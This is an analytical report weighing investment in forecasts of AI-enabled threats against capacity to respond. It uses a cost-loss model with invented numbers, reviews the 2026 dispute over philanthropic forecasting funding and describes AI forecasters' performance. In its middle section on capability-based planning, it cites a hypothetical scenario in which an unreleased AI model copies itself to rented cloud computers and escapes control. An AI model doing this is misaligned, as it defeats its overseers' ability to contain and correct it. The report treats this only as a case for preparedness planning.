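# Better forecasts of AI threats or stronger capacity to act on warnings: where to invest

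## What is being compared, and how to compare it

An AI-enabled threat is a harm that AI systems make easier, cheaper or more likely, such as an automated cyberattack on a hospital network or help for someone trying to build a biological weapon. Governments, companies and philanthropic funders can spend money on protecting society from such harms in two broad ways. They can pay for better forecasts, so that people learn earlier and more reliably what is coming, or for the staff, legal powers, stockpiles and rehearsed procedures needed to respond.

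Choosing between forecasting and the capacity to respond means comparing what additional spending on each would add. Someone can think forecasting is very valuable and still think the next dollar should go elsewhere. In 2026 this became a public dispute over philanthropic funding for forecasting. One camp holds that warnings are plentiful but governments do not act on them, so better forecasts add little while response remains the bottleneck. The other camp replies that governments fail to act because they disagree about the warnings or do not believe them, and that better forecasts create the agreement and belief needed for action.

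In this report, a forecast is a stated probability or estimate of a future event that someone can later check. It becomes a warning when it reaches a person who could act on it. "Warning" needs a definition because specialists use the word loosely. In a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, Proctor (2024) found little consensus among American intelligence professionals on how to define it, and that its many subtypes ("strategic", "tactical", "operational") often contradict one another across the literature.

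### One warning, from detection to action

In an invented case, testers at a government institute find that an unreleased model can break into the software that keeps hospital records, faster and more cheaply than a skilled human team (this is detection). A panel then forecasts a 30% chance that models anyone can download will match the result within a year. It also estimates that a serious attack is twice as likely if hospitals leave the flaw open. This is a conditional forecast, which gives the odds with and without a given policy. Somebody has to deliver the warning to an official whose job covers it, if there is one. The official has to believe it, or at least be willing to rely on its source (this is credibility). A minister has to decide to spend money and accept complaints from hospital managers. Then engineers have to patch the systems before the attackers arrive.

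The warning can be lost at any of these points. In the American system, as *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes it, information passes through people in several roles before it reaches a policymaker with authority to decide, and a wrong perception can enter at each handover. Some governments write the stages into law. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that China's Emergency Response Law divides the work into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI as well.

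Money for forecasting enters mostly at the start of the chain. It buys evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do; it buys data on trends, such as how fast test scores rise or costs fall; and it buys panels of people who estimate what comes next. Open Philanthropy's grant page *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* gives the price of one panel: $1,071,000 over two years, for AI experts who forecast capabilities, adoption and economic effects. The product is a stream of dated estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* comes from one monthly round of such questions, on AI's contribution to AI research and on the valuations and hiring of technology companies. (A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on checked questions.)

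Money for response pays for people on duty, drills, the legal work behind a power to order a shutdown, and reserve funds that a ministry can draw on without waiting for a budget vote. For example, according to the European Commission, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, will spend €36 million over three years on the EU Cybersecurity Reserve. This pays for incident-response services from trusted private providers, whom member states and EU institutions can call in when a large attack hits. That is €12 million a year, more than twenty times the cost of the panel.

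Decision-makers must receive and believe a forecast before they act on it, and either budget can pay for the work this takes. A forecasting group can publish its track record and brief ministers, and a ministry can hire an analyst who knows how to use probabilities. In *The key to intelligence success*, Wirtz places much of the duty on the warning side, arguing that intelligence analysts and their managers have to establish the connection with those who must act before the crisis comes.

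### Failures of detection and failures of action

After harm occurs, the first step is to determine whether the warning or the response failed. Proctor (2025), reviewing *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, describes the scheme that its editors, Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie, apply to sixteen episodes. In a Type A failure, the intelligence service does not detect the threat or does not communicate it. In a Type B failure, policymakers receive the warning but do not act. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026) makes the same distinction for technology. The Morris worm of 1988, a self-copying program that halted about a tenth of the early internet within a day, was a failure of detection because no agency was watching for such programs. The gene-edited babies announced in China in 2018 were a failure of action. Scientists had debated the danger for years and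 largely agreed that nobody should do it yet, but no binding rule prevented it.

Failures of detection are hard to separate from failures to act on warnings. The GW commentary classifies the early spread of COVID-19 as a detection failure, although it acknowledges that early warning signs existed. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* lists the same episode among valid warnings that never led to decisions. *Warnings Unheeded, Again* finds both kinds of failure: strategic warnings came years ahead, specific intelligence on the actual outbreak came too late, and policymakers lacked receptivity, a willingness to listen to intelligence and act on it. The episode is a failure to act if one counts the general warning that a pandemic would come, but a failure of detection if one counts the specific warning about this virus.

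Public-health agencies have started to time each link separately, which is better than arguing over famous cases. Their 7-1-7 target allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven days to complete the first response. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers 1,435 health events in Thailand from January 2024 to June 2025. Staff met the detection target in 85% of events, the notification target in 73% and the response target in 83%. They met all three in 50%. Multiplying the three shares gives 52%, so the links there fail more or less independently, and each one lowers the share of events that meet all three targets. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics* reports that in Cambodia, across 58 events, staff met the detection target in 62%, the notification target in 88%, the response target in 86% and all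 three in 48%, which is also close to the product of the three shares, 47%.

The weakest link was notification in Thailand and detection in Cambodia, not response. The gap was wider still for dangerous communicable diseases in Thailand, with 71% detected on time and 99% responded to on time. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, which covers five countries, leans slightly the other way. Its median event took six days to detect, none to notify and eight to complete the early response, which is one day over the target. So we can't assume in advance that response is the bottleneck. But these numbers make response look better than it is, because the first steps against an outbreak are routine and cheap compared with closing schools or borders, and a health officer can take them without the political courage a minister would need for such closures. The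 numbers also make detection look better than it is, because they leave out outbreaks that nobody noticed.

Failures to act can come from a lack of capacity or a lack of will. Response capacity is the staff, money, legal powers, stockpiles and procedures that action requires. Will is the readiness of those in charge to use them and accept the political consequences. Together they determine responsiveness, the chance that those in charge act on a warning in time. Suppose officials are willing to act on half of all warnings and have the means to act in time on 40% of those. Responsiveness is then 0.2, and raising that 40% to 80% would double it. If officials always have the means but are willing to act on only one warning in five, responsiveness is also 0.2, but adding staff would not raise it.

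*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to find out what capacity an AI emergency would call for. They define a capability as a function applied to a target, such as containing a deployed model, and capacity as how much of that capability a given government has. In one of their scenarios, an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. A planner can ask who would notice, which agency would be responsible, and what legal power could force the cloud company to cut the model off. The answers do not depend on how likely the scenario is. Mengesha and colleagues also point out that reporting laws such as California's SB-53, in force since January 2026, are written on the assumption that the recipient can trace, contain and repair whatever a company reports, but that nobody has specified that recipient's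 job.

Twelve of the 13 capabilities rated in the pilot needed preparation in advance. Existing institutions could partly absorb biological and cyber crises but were less ready for loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's command. These ratings are limited evidence because the team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities it had listed, rated each at most twice, and used no outside raters. The team also assumed a generically competent government instead of assessing a real one, so the pilot provides evidence about what a response would need but hardly any about how often a state would manage it.

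### A model of what a warning is worth

The standard tool for valuing forecasts comes from meteorology. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces this cost-loss model back to the early twentieth century. A user can pay C in advance to protect against a bad event, such as ice on a road, or go unprotected and lose L if it happens. To minimize average expense, the user should protect whenever the probability of the event exceeds C/L. Richardson cites a ratio of 0.125 for winter road-gritting, so gritting is worthwhile when the chance of ice exceeds one in eight. For orchard owners the ratio is between 0.02 and 0.05.

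Warnings are imperfect in two ways, and a single "accuracy" score hides the difference. The hit rate is the share of real threats that draw a warning. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-threats that draw one anyway. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, writes the expected loss of a user who obeys every warning in terms of these two rates, the frequency of the event, and C and L. Two additions make his expression fit the present question. Action against an AI-enabled threat will seldom avert the whole loss, so the averted share has to enter. And those in charge may not act at all. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, had already put that into the weather model, as a compliance rate. The result is

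V = a[p·h·e·L − C(p·h + (1−p)·f)]

where

- V is the expected benefit of the whole arrangement, compared with never acting;
- p is the chance that the threat is real in a given period;
- h is the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate;
- L is the loss if the threat strikes and nobody has acted;
- e is the share of that loss that action averts;
- C is the cost of acting;
- a is responsiveness, the chance that those in charge act on a warning in time.

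The first term in the bracket is the gain from true alarms, where the threat is real (p), a warning comes (h), and action saves a share e of L. The second term is the cost of acting, which is C whether the alarm is true (probability p·h) or false (probability (1−p)·f). Everything after the forecast, from delivery to the engineers' patch, is included in a.

Some invented numbers show how the formula behaves. Suppose the threat has a 10% chance of being real and L is 100 in any unit of money. Warnings catch 70% of real threats and sound for 10% of non-threats. Acting costs 2 and averts 60% of the loss. Those in charge act on one warning in five. The bracket is then (0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 100) − 2 × (0.07 + 0.09) = 4.2 − 0.32 = 3.88, and multiplying by 0.2 gives V = 0.776. The next table changes one number at a time by ten percentage points.

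| Change | V | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.776 | |
| False-alarm rate f from 0.1 to 0 | 0.812 | 0.036 |
| Hit rate h from 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.892 | 0.116 |
| Averted share e from 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.916 | 0.140 |
| Responsiveness a from 0.2 to 0.3 | 1.164 | 0.388 |

Raising responsiveness (a) by ten points adds more than three times as much to V as raising the hit rate (h) by ten points. Without false alarms, the formula simplifies to V = a·h·p·(e·L − C). Because a and h are multiplied together, an extra point is worth more on whichever is smaller, and here a is 0.2 and h is 0.7. With false alarms included, an extra point on a still adds more than an extra point on h as long as a is below about 0.67.

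This is a formal version of the bottleneck argument, and it depends on the world's hit rate for AI-enabled threats already being fairly high and its responsiveness being low. The Cipher Brief asserts the same about intelligence in general ("the bottleneck is rarely analytical") and cites the August 2001 briefing on al-Qaeda, Crimea in 2014, the fall of Kabul in 2021 and the signals before Hamas's attack of October 2023. Wirtz reads 9/11 the same way, arguing that analysts and police knew some operation was imminent but did not turn that foreboding into timely action. Such examples are weak evidence about the hit rate because they come without a denominator and are chosen by starting from disasters and looking back for a warning. That method leaves out the warnings that officials acted on, since no disaster followed to write about, and the many warnings that came to nothing.

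Mengesha and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They argue that AI is hard to predict, noting that expert estimates of its timing differ by orders of magnitude and that the UK's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. They recommend preparing capabilities that help across many scenarios instead. If they are right, even heavy spending on forecasting would raise h only slightly. But this kind of planning still needs some forecasting and warning. They concede that the choice of scenarios implicitly gives some futures more weight than others, and that the method doesn't show when to build a capability that only some futures require.

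### When accuracy raises belief

The table treats h and a as independent. According to the credibility argument, they change together because people rely on a source that has been right, so spending on accuracy also increases responsiveness.

In the model, the two investments are equal if ten points of accuracy also lift responsiveness by about six points, from 20% to 26%, which is not an unreasonable gain to hope for. Raising h from 0.7 to 0.8 increases the bracket from 3.88 to 4.46, so a must be 0.261 for V to reach 1.164, the value that raising a by ten points would have produced directly. With a side-effect larger than six points, forecasting is the better investment per point, even if response is the weak link.

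Roulston and Smith modelled how false alarms reduce compliance with warnings, using Aesop's shepherd boy as their example. Six villagers who leave their work for an hour, at $10 each, lose $60, while a wolf takes perhaps three sheep worth $200 each. The ratio of cost to loss is 0.1, so the boy is right to shout at a 10% chance of a wolf, even though up to nine in ten shouts will then be false. But the villagers stop coming after two or three false alarms. Roulston and Smith therefore assume that compliance rises with the warning threshold, the probability at which the forecaster issues a warning. In the simplest case, compliance equals the threshold, all forecast probabilities are equally common, and acting costs little relative to the potential loss. The best threshold is then 58%, whereas it would be near zero if the villagers always obeyed. The UK Met Office was using 60% for its early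 warnings of severe weather. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.01 and users mildly intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold from 1% to about 30% cut the expected cost by more than half.

This supports the credibility argument with two reservations. First, the forecaster in Roulston and Smith's model becomes believable by warning less often, not by forecasting better, and so misses more real threats. For rare events and users very intolerant of false alarms, adjusting the warning threshold saved less than 5%. Second, Roulston and Smith assumed the curve linking false alarms to compliance, and they call the real one poorly understood. Later work also assumes this loss of trust rather than measuring it. For example, *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* adds a penalty chosen by the modeller.

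Roulston and Smith use "false alarm rate" to mean the share of warnings that prove false, which is what listeners experience and can be far higher than f. In the worked example f is only 10%, yet 56% of all warnings are false, because non-threats are nine times as common as threats. Halving f to 5% lowers that share to 39%. If belief depends on the share of warnings that come true, reducing false alarms may be one of the most rewarding improvements, although it looked like the least rewarding in the table.

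Two papers on how people use weather forecasts bear on the size of the link. *Getting the Most out of Ensemble Forecasts* shows that users usually have to think a forecast is highly accurate before they see any value in it. It also shows that perceived value can stay flat while perceived accuracy rises, and offers this as one reason uptake often doesn't grow after a forecasting system improves. If belief moves in steps like this, ten points of accuracy might raise *a* by nothing or by a great deal, depending on how close users already were to trusting the source. *What is the true value of forecasts?* drops the assumption that users know how good a forecast is and has them learn from experience. They then benefit less from forecasts than the standard model predicts, and the shortfall is greatest for forecasts of middling skill, which is probably the kind we can hope for on AI.

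Forecasts can also raise responsiveness in a way that has little to do with trust. The casebook that Proctor reviewed includes an episode from Norway, the attempted sale of a technology company to a Russia-connected buyer. Earlier general warnings about hostile acquisitions had led the government to create a legal framework, so officials had a power to use when the specific warning arrived. In the model, this is a case where spending on forecasting raised *a*.

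### When readier action does harm

So far a higher a has always been good. It multiplies the bracket, though, and the bracket can be negative.

Now h, e and L stay as before, but the threat is rare (p = 0.02), false alarms are common (f = 0.3), and acting is expensive (C = 20), as halting a widely used AI service for a month might be. Acting on true alarms prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 100, or 0.84. The expected cost of acting on all alarms, true and false, is 20 × (0.014 + 0.294), or 6.16. The bracket is therefore −5.32, and every extra point of responsiveness makes society worse off. A government that ignores these warnings is right to do so, whatever its reasons. Even with a perfect hit rate (h = 1), the bracket is still −5.08. Acting on the warnings breaks even only if the false-alarm rate f falls to about 3%.

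Richardson's rule explains why. When protection averts 60% of the loss, the rule is to act if the probability of the threat exceeds C/(e·L), which here is 20/60, or one in three. But only 4.5% of the warnings in this example are true. Stephenson's general condition is a minimum ratio of hit rate (h) to false-alarm rate (f), which rises as the event gets rarer. Adapted to partial protection, it is h/f > [C/(e·L − C)]·[(1−p)/p]. The ratio must exceed 0.31 in the first example, where it is 7, and 24.5 in the second, where it is 2.3. He shows that for vanishingly rare events, expected loss depends far more on false alarms than on hits, and a warning system is worthwhile only if it issues warnings much less often than the event occurs.

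This matters a good deal for catastrophic AI-enabled threats, because people describe them as both improbable and expensive to prevent. Where the bracket is negative, accuracy has to come before responsiveness, the reverse of the order in the bottleneck argument. The problem doesn't arise when measures are cheap. If C is 2 again and everything else in the second example is unchanged, the bracket is 0.22, so acting on even these loose warnings is just about worthwhile.

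Stephenson also gives a reason to tolerate more false alarms than this arithmetic supports. Expected loss treats one loss of 100 as equal to a hundred losses of 1, but a society may well care more about avoiding the single disaster. He therefore looks at a high quantile of the loss distribution, which measures how large losses can get in a bad month. In his example, a hazard strikes one day in thirty, and guarding against it costs a tenth of the loss. Average loss is then lowest at a false-alarm rate of 8%, while the high quantile is lowest at 23%. Someone who mainly fears the worst case can reasonably want a more sensitive alarm, and greater readiness to act on it, than the formula for V would support.

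### Limits of the model

A point of hit rate and a point of responsiveness may cost very different amounts. With the first set of invented numbers, responsiveness is the better buy only if ten points of it cost less than about 3.3 times as much as ten points of hit rate. The panel and the cyber reserve differ in price by much more than that, but without an estimate of how many points each would add, their prices don't show which is the better buy. Some gains in responsiveness may cost almost nothing. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead agency for each type of crisis in advance and checking which contacts at companies and allied regulators would take part, and they regard both steps as close to budget-neutral.

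It may also be impossible to improve capacity in ten-point steps. In the same pilot, some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, so a government with only some of the necessary capabilities might in effect have none. Suppose each of twelve necessary capabilities is ready 90% of the time, independently of the others. All twelve would be ready together only 28% of the time, and perfecting one of them would raise that by about three percentage points.

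Using the same a for true and false alarms is another simplification. Officials with competent staff will check a warning before they act, and they will usually find more evidence if the threat is real. In the second example, action would break even when officials were about ten and a half times as likely to act on a true alarm as on a false one. Analysts inside the responding agency might achieve some of that difference. Their salaries come from the response budget, but their work has the same effect as a lower false-alarm rate, so the division between spending on forecasts and spending on response is partly a matter of bookkeeping.

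Some capacity helps even without a warning. V measures the benefit relative to never acting, whereas Richardson compares a forecast with the better of two blind policies, never protecting and always protecting. In the first example, always protecting costs 2 and averts an expected 6, for a net gain of 4. That is more than the 3.88 that warnings would yield if officials obeyed every one, and about five times the 0.776 they would yield if officials obeyed one in five. More accurate warnings can still be worth more than permanent protection: with a hit rate of 80% and full obedience, they yield 4.46. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (2026) scores epidemic models with this sort of comparison. A model gets a negative score when a decision-maker would have done better using only the historical frequency of the event. Routine security patching is a form of permanent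 protection, and a response fund can also support protection when there are few incidents. ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025), for example, provides for converting unused expert days into preparedness services.

Finally, the model has one decision-maker with one C and one L. Warnings about AI go to ministries, laboratories, hospitals and insurers, whose costs differ enormously. Richardson describes a weather forecast that was worth up to 40% as much as a perfect one to users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3, but worth nothing to users with a ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6. In *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*, Doswell and Brooks concluded from such complications that theory could contribute little to decisions about a weather service's budget beyond showing where the complexity comes from. They thought credible answers would have to come from measuring what forecasts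 are worth in practice, which forecasters could not do without working much more closely with the people who use them.

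## The 2026 dispute over philanthropic money for forecasting

At the start of 2026, Coefficient Giving, the American philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, was inviting applications for new forecasting grants. Its *Request for Proposals* set out a plan to give around $8–10 million, typically in grants of $100,000 to $1 million, for AI systems that make forecasts and tools that help people reason, such as fact-checkers. The funder stopped taking applications on 7 February and announced on 25 February that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It would still evaluate the proposals it had received, but expected to fund fewer projects than planned.

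The fund closed on 30 March, but Coefficient Giving continues to make what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. Neither announcement gives a reason, and the closure is poor evidence that the funder had decided forecasting doesn't work. *Funding for Programs and Events on Global Catastrophic Risk* (2026), posted on 19 March by CSDE, a University of Washington research centre, relays a Coefficient Giving call that still lists forecasting among the subjects it will support. Another grantmaker, EA Funds, lists forecasting among the supporting fields its new Transformative AI Fund will pay for.

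### Abramovitch's case for stopping

Soon after the closure, Marcus Abramovitch argued that donors should go further and stop funding forecasting altogether. He published *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026) on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to direct charity to where it does the most good. Abramovitch is a skilled forecaster himself and was ranked first on the prediction site Manifold for about a year.

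Abramovitch estimates that donors in the movement have put nearly $100 million into forecasting, including tens of millions for the Forecasting Research Institute and millions a year for Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Some donors defend long shots as "hits-based giving", in which a few great successes make up for many failures. Abramovitch accepts this reasoning but says it also requires donors to stop when no success comes. After this much spending, he thinks, somebody should be able to show that "this forecasting happened, and now we have made demonstrably better decisions". In other fields, he can point to hens that no longer live in cages, lives saved from malaria, and AI bills that passed or nearly passed. He suspects that forecasting keeps its funding because it is fun and has become part of the movement's culture.

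Abramovitch also argues that if forecasts were useful, most of the money would go to teams answering important questions, whereas donors have mostly paid for platforms and tools. A forecaster from the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, agreed that donors had misallocated most of the money, but said that the Centre earns most of its income from organisations that want forecasts for their own decisions. He also corrected Abramovitch, who had listed the Centre as receiving millions in grants. Abramovitch conceded this and said he had added up totals from the funder's spreadsheets, so the $100 million is a rough figure.

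Even if the total is right, it describes what past spending achieved on average, and the next grant could do better or worse. Demanding visible results would also rule out much emergency preparedness, since a stockpile or a well-drilled response team produces none in a year without a disaster. Abramovitch mostly compares forecasting with work on farm animals and global health, so even if he is right that donors should spend less on forecasting, it doesn't follow that they should spend the savings on responding to AI-enabled threats.

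### The sums involved

Commenters on Abramovitch's post gave other totals. One put the Forecasting Fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million. Another guessed that forecasting receives perhaps $10 million a year of the money for AI and the long-term future, and only if one counts projects such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do. That guess is lower than the reported spending of one fund, so the two commenters must be counting differently. For scale, Coefficient Giving says it directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes.

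| Sum | What it covers | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly $100 million | Forecasting grants over the years | Abramovitch's estimate |
| $15.9 million | The Forecasting Fund in 2025 | A commenter |
| $8–10 million | One call for AI forecasting and reasoning tools, as planned | Coefficient Giving |
| Over $1 billion | All causes in 2025 | Coefficient Giving |
| €36 million | The EU Cybersecurity Reserve over three years | European Commission |

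The Forecasting Fund's reported spending in 2025 was of the same order as the €12 million a year that the EU pays for its reserve of outside experts on cyberattacks. But that reserve is one small scheme on top of the response teams that national governments maintain. Total spending on AI resilience, public or philanthropic, would be a better comparison, but neither side of the dispute offers a figure for it. The available figures therefore don't show whether society as a whole spends too much on forecasts relative to response.

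They do allow a rough test of whether the fund was worth its cost. It took at most 1.6% of what Coefficient Giving directed that year, so it would have paid for itself if better forecasts made the rest of the giving about 1.6% more effective. If forecasts bear on only a fifth of the giving, that fifth would have to become about 8% more effective. Neither figure is absurdly high, but nobody has measured how much better forecasts improve the giving.

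### Rosenberg's reply, and what outsiders can check

Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied in a comment under Abramovitch's post. He shares many of the concerns but says that much of the institute's influence on decisions is not public. He says its research has informed AI companies' scaling policies, the rules a company uses to decide what safeguards a more capable model needs. The institute has also advised senior US national security officials. Its persuasion tournament, in which experts and superforecasters debated catastrophic risks, partly inspired Coefficient Giving's call for better tests of AI.

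The story about the tests is the easiest to check, because Coefficient Giving's public write-up cites the tournament. But Rosenberg's only evidence that the tournament influenced the decision is that someone told his team it did. The decision-maker also funded forecasting, which made it about the most receptive audience a forecaster could have. Outsiders can also confirm that the International AI Safety Report, RAND and major newspapers cite the institute. A citation shows that a writer found a number useful, which is some evidence that the institute is credible but very little evidence that anyone acted on its work.

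The claims about scaling policies and national security are the most relevant to AI-enabled threats, but outsiders can't check them at all. Confidentiality is a plausible reason, since companies and security agencies seldom let advisers publish their advice, but it would also hide failures. A funder could pay an independent evaluator to read the confidential cases, interview the clients and publish a verdict without revealing the details. Rosenberg himself would like research organisations' impact to be compared more intensively.

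Rosenberg thinks the fair comparison is with public data projects such as Our World in Data and think-tanks such as GovAI, whose benefits are widely spread and hard to trace. That is a reasonable description of the work, but it doesn't establish that the work is worth its cost, because he admits that most attempts to evaluate such organisations have disappointed him. He also argues that governments and philanthropists are spending many billions on AI policy, so a very small fraction of that is a sensible price for a clearer view of the facts.

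Rosenberg's own criticisms of his field weaken the credibility argument more than anything in the original post does. He says that typical experts and superforecasters have often underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and that the institute has yet to identify the people whose forecasts on AI deserve trust. Forecasters can't earn trust through accuracy if they keep making errors in the same direction. He also finds it hard to produce conditional forecasts that meet decision-makers' needs. He thinks numbers work best alongside in-depth research, as when a detailed analysis of AI-related biological risk accompanied the institute's own study of the subject, but nobody has done that research on most topics.

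### Which kinds of forecasting to fund

A grantmaker at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, thought the debate under Abramovitch's post was running together several kinds of spending. He distinguished four:

- calibration, meaning new techniques for more accurate forecasts;
- diffusion, meaning attempts to make forecasting more common, for example through new platforms;
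- capacity, meaning work to establish forecasting inside influential institutions;
- public goods, meaning support for organisations whose forecasts many others use.

He is a superforecaster, but he doubts that more money for precise calibration is worthwhile. He knows of no consequential institution that could usefully respond differently to a 63% forecast than to a 65% one.

The cost-loss model supports his point for probabilities in that range. A forecast changes the right decision only if it crosses the threshold at which action becomes worthwhile, and a shift of two points rarely does. His point is weaker for improbable catastrophes, where the potential loss is so large that a two-point error can do great harm. In the first worked example of the previous section, action is worthwhile once the probability exceeds 3.3%, so moving from 2% to 4% reverses the decision. But checking whether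 any forecaster can reliably tell 2% from 4% would take hundreds of comparable cases.

The grantmaker is more hopeful about capacity. He investigated a large grant that started a forecasting practice at an international security think-tank. Almost everyone he interviewed regarded good forecasts as nearly a by-product and valued the work of producing them. That work includes writing useful questions, bringing disagreements into the open and making people's judgments comparable. Such grants are classed as forecasting spending, but if they succeed they increase responsiveness, because the people who learn to forecast work close to the decision. He also disagrees with Abramovitch that enough time has passed to draw conclusions from the lack of public results.

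### Sempere's proposals for rapid response

Nuño Sempere, who also comes from the forecasting community, wants money for response as well as for forecasts. He has an interest in the outcome because he runs Sentinel, which searches millions of news items a week for signs of large-scale catastrophe. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* argues that useful foresight may extend only a few years in geopolitics, and perhaps much less in a field changing as fast as AI. The next danger may be one that nobody anticipated. Attackers also adapt, so heavy investment against biological weapons could lead them to choose another method. Sempere concludes that society should invest in rapid response, including to unprecedented emergencies, in addition to measures against identifiable threats.

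His second proposal ties money to forecasts in advance. A donor might pledge $100 million, to be released once an AI-enabled cyberattack has caused more than $1 billion in damage. The donor could also agree to release it earlier, when a trusted forecast of such an attack reaches 5%, 50% or 75%. A donor who thinks the attack will never happen can make the pledge at little expected cost, as a hedge against being wrong. Sempere insists that foresight is useless unless someone connects it to a decision, and the pledge does this before the warning comes. In the model, the pledge would raise *a*, because nobody would have to find the will to pay during a crisis.

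How much a pledge should release depends heavily on the probability that triggers it. If the attack would cause $1 billion in damage, the expected damage at a 5% probability is $50 million. Spending the whole $100 million then would cost more than it could be expected to save, even if it were certain to prevent the attack. At 50%, the expected damage is $500 million, and the money would need to avert only a fifth of it to break even. So a sensible pledge would release a small sum at 5% and most of the rest at higher probabilities, unless the attack would cause much more than $1 billion in damage.

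Mengesha and colleagues judged that nearly all of the crisis capabilities they rated need advance preparation. A fund that opens a week before an attack would be too late to train a team. Using a public market price as the trigger would also be risky, since anyone who stood to receive the $100 million might have an incentive to push the price up. Sempere doesn't discuss that danger, but he warns that people can turn forecasts into propaganda by asking leading questions or choosing sympathetic forecasters.

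### How good AI forecasters are in late 2026

Rosenberg expects AI to make high-quality forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster, which could change what is worth funding. On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI forecasters are already about as good as the best humans. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a Metaculus contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be luck (p = 0.935), though four of them ranked above every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

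On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer estimates he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the humans who enter the cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions run for four months at most.

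AI probably matched human superforecasters somewhat sooner than forecasters expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had projected that this would happen in November 2026. By July the institute thought it probably had, based on ForecastBench, its continuing test of AI forecasters. Metaculus (2026) had projected in February that AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. However, it was tracking general-purpose models with a standard prompt, which lag behind systems built for forecasting.

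The claim about ForecastBench is open to dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that its superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, and that they normally do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has a financial stake in the answer. The summer contest on Metaculus used current human forecasts, which answers part of the objection, but it doesn't address the complaint that decision-makers didn't help choose ForecastBench's questions.

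Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms, and entrants normally see the platform's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared 527 entries with the price the entrants had been shown. After correction for multiple tests, 442 did significantly worse than the price and none did significantly better. The best AI system and the median superforecaster came closest. When the institute withheld the price from its own baseline models, they scored 51.5, where always answering 50% would score 50. The specially built systems may do better without a price. But a minister asking about a novel threat will usually have no market price to start from, so poor performance without one could matter more for policy than the headline result.

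### If forecasts become nearly free

Judging by the quoted prices, the fall in price that Rosenberg expects has already happened. Hindustan Times reports that hiring human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked a commercial AI forecaster a question about the common cold and got an answer in five minutes for $8, which is about 1,250 times cheaper.

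This favours spending on forecasts, but only a small amount. In the previous section's example, ten points of responsiveness were worth about 3.3 times as much as ten points of hit rate, so if the hit rate becomes a hundred times cheaper to raise, it is easily the better buy. But a thousand questions at $8 each cost only $8,000, and a donor with a million dollars would need something else to spend the rest on. A higher hit rate also makes responsiveness more valuable. If the hit rate in the example rises from 70% to 80%, each extra point of responsiveness is worth 15% more.

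Low prices could also make forecasts more useful. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the real challenge may be using forecasts, because knowing the probability of one outcome isn't enough to decide what to do. Decision-makers also need to know why something is likely and what would change the odds, which means exploring many alternatives. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations. At the prices above, one forecast for each combination would cost about $8,000 from an AI and over $10 million from human superforecasters.

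Nobody has yet shown that AI forecasts conditional questions well. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. The institute's experts still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters and were preparing a new test. AI forecasters also have no long record on questions that take years to resolve, and both they and human superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. The forecasts that would be most useful against AI-enabled threats therefore have the least evidence behind them. Testing them is a good use of philanthropic money because private customers have less reason to pay for it. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of Preseen says hedge funds are the quickest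 buyers of AI forecasts because they can move fast when they see a profit.

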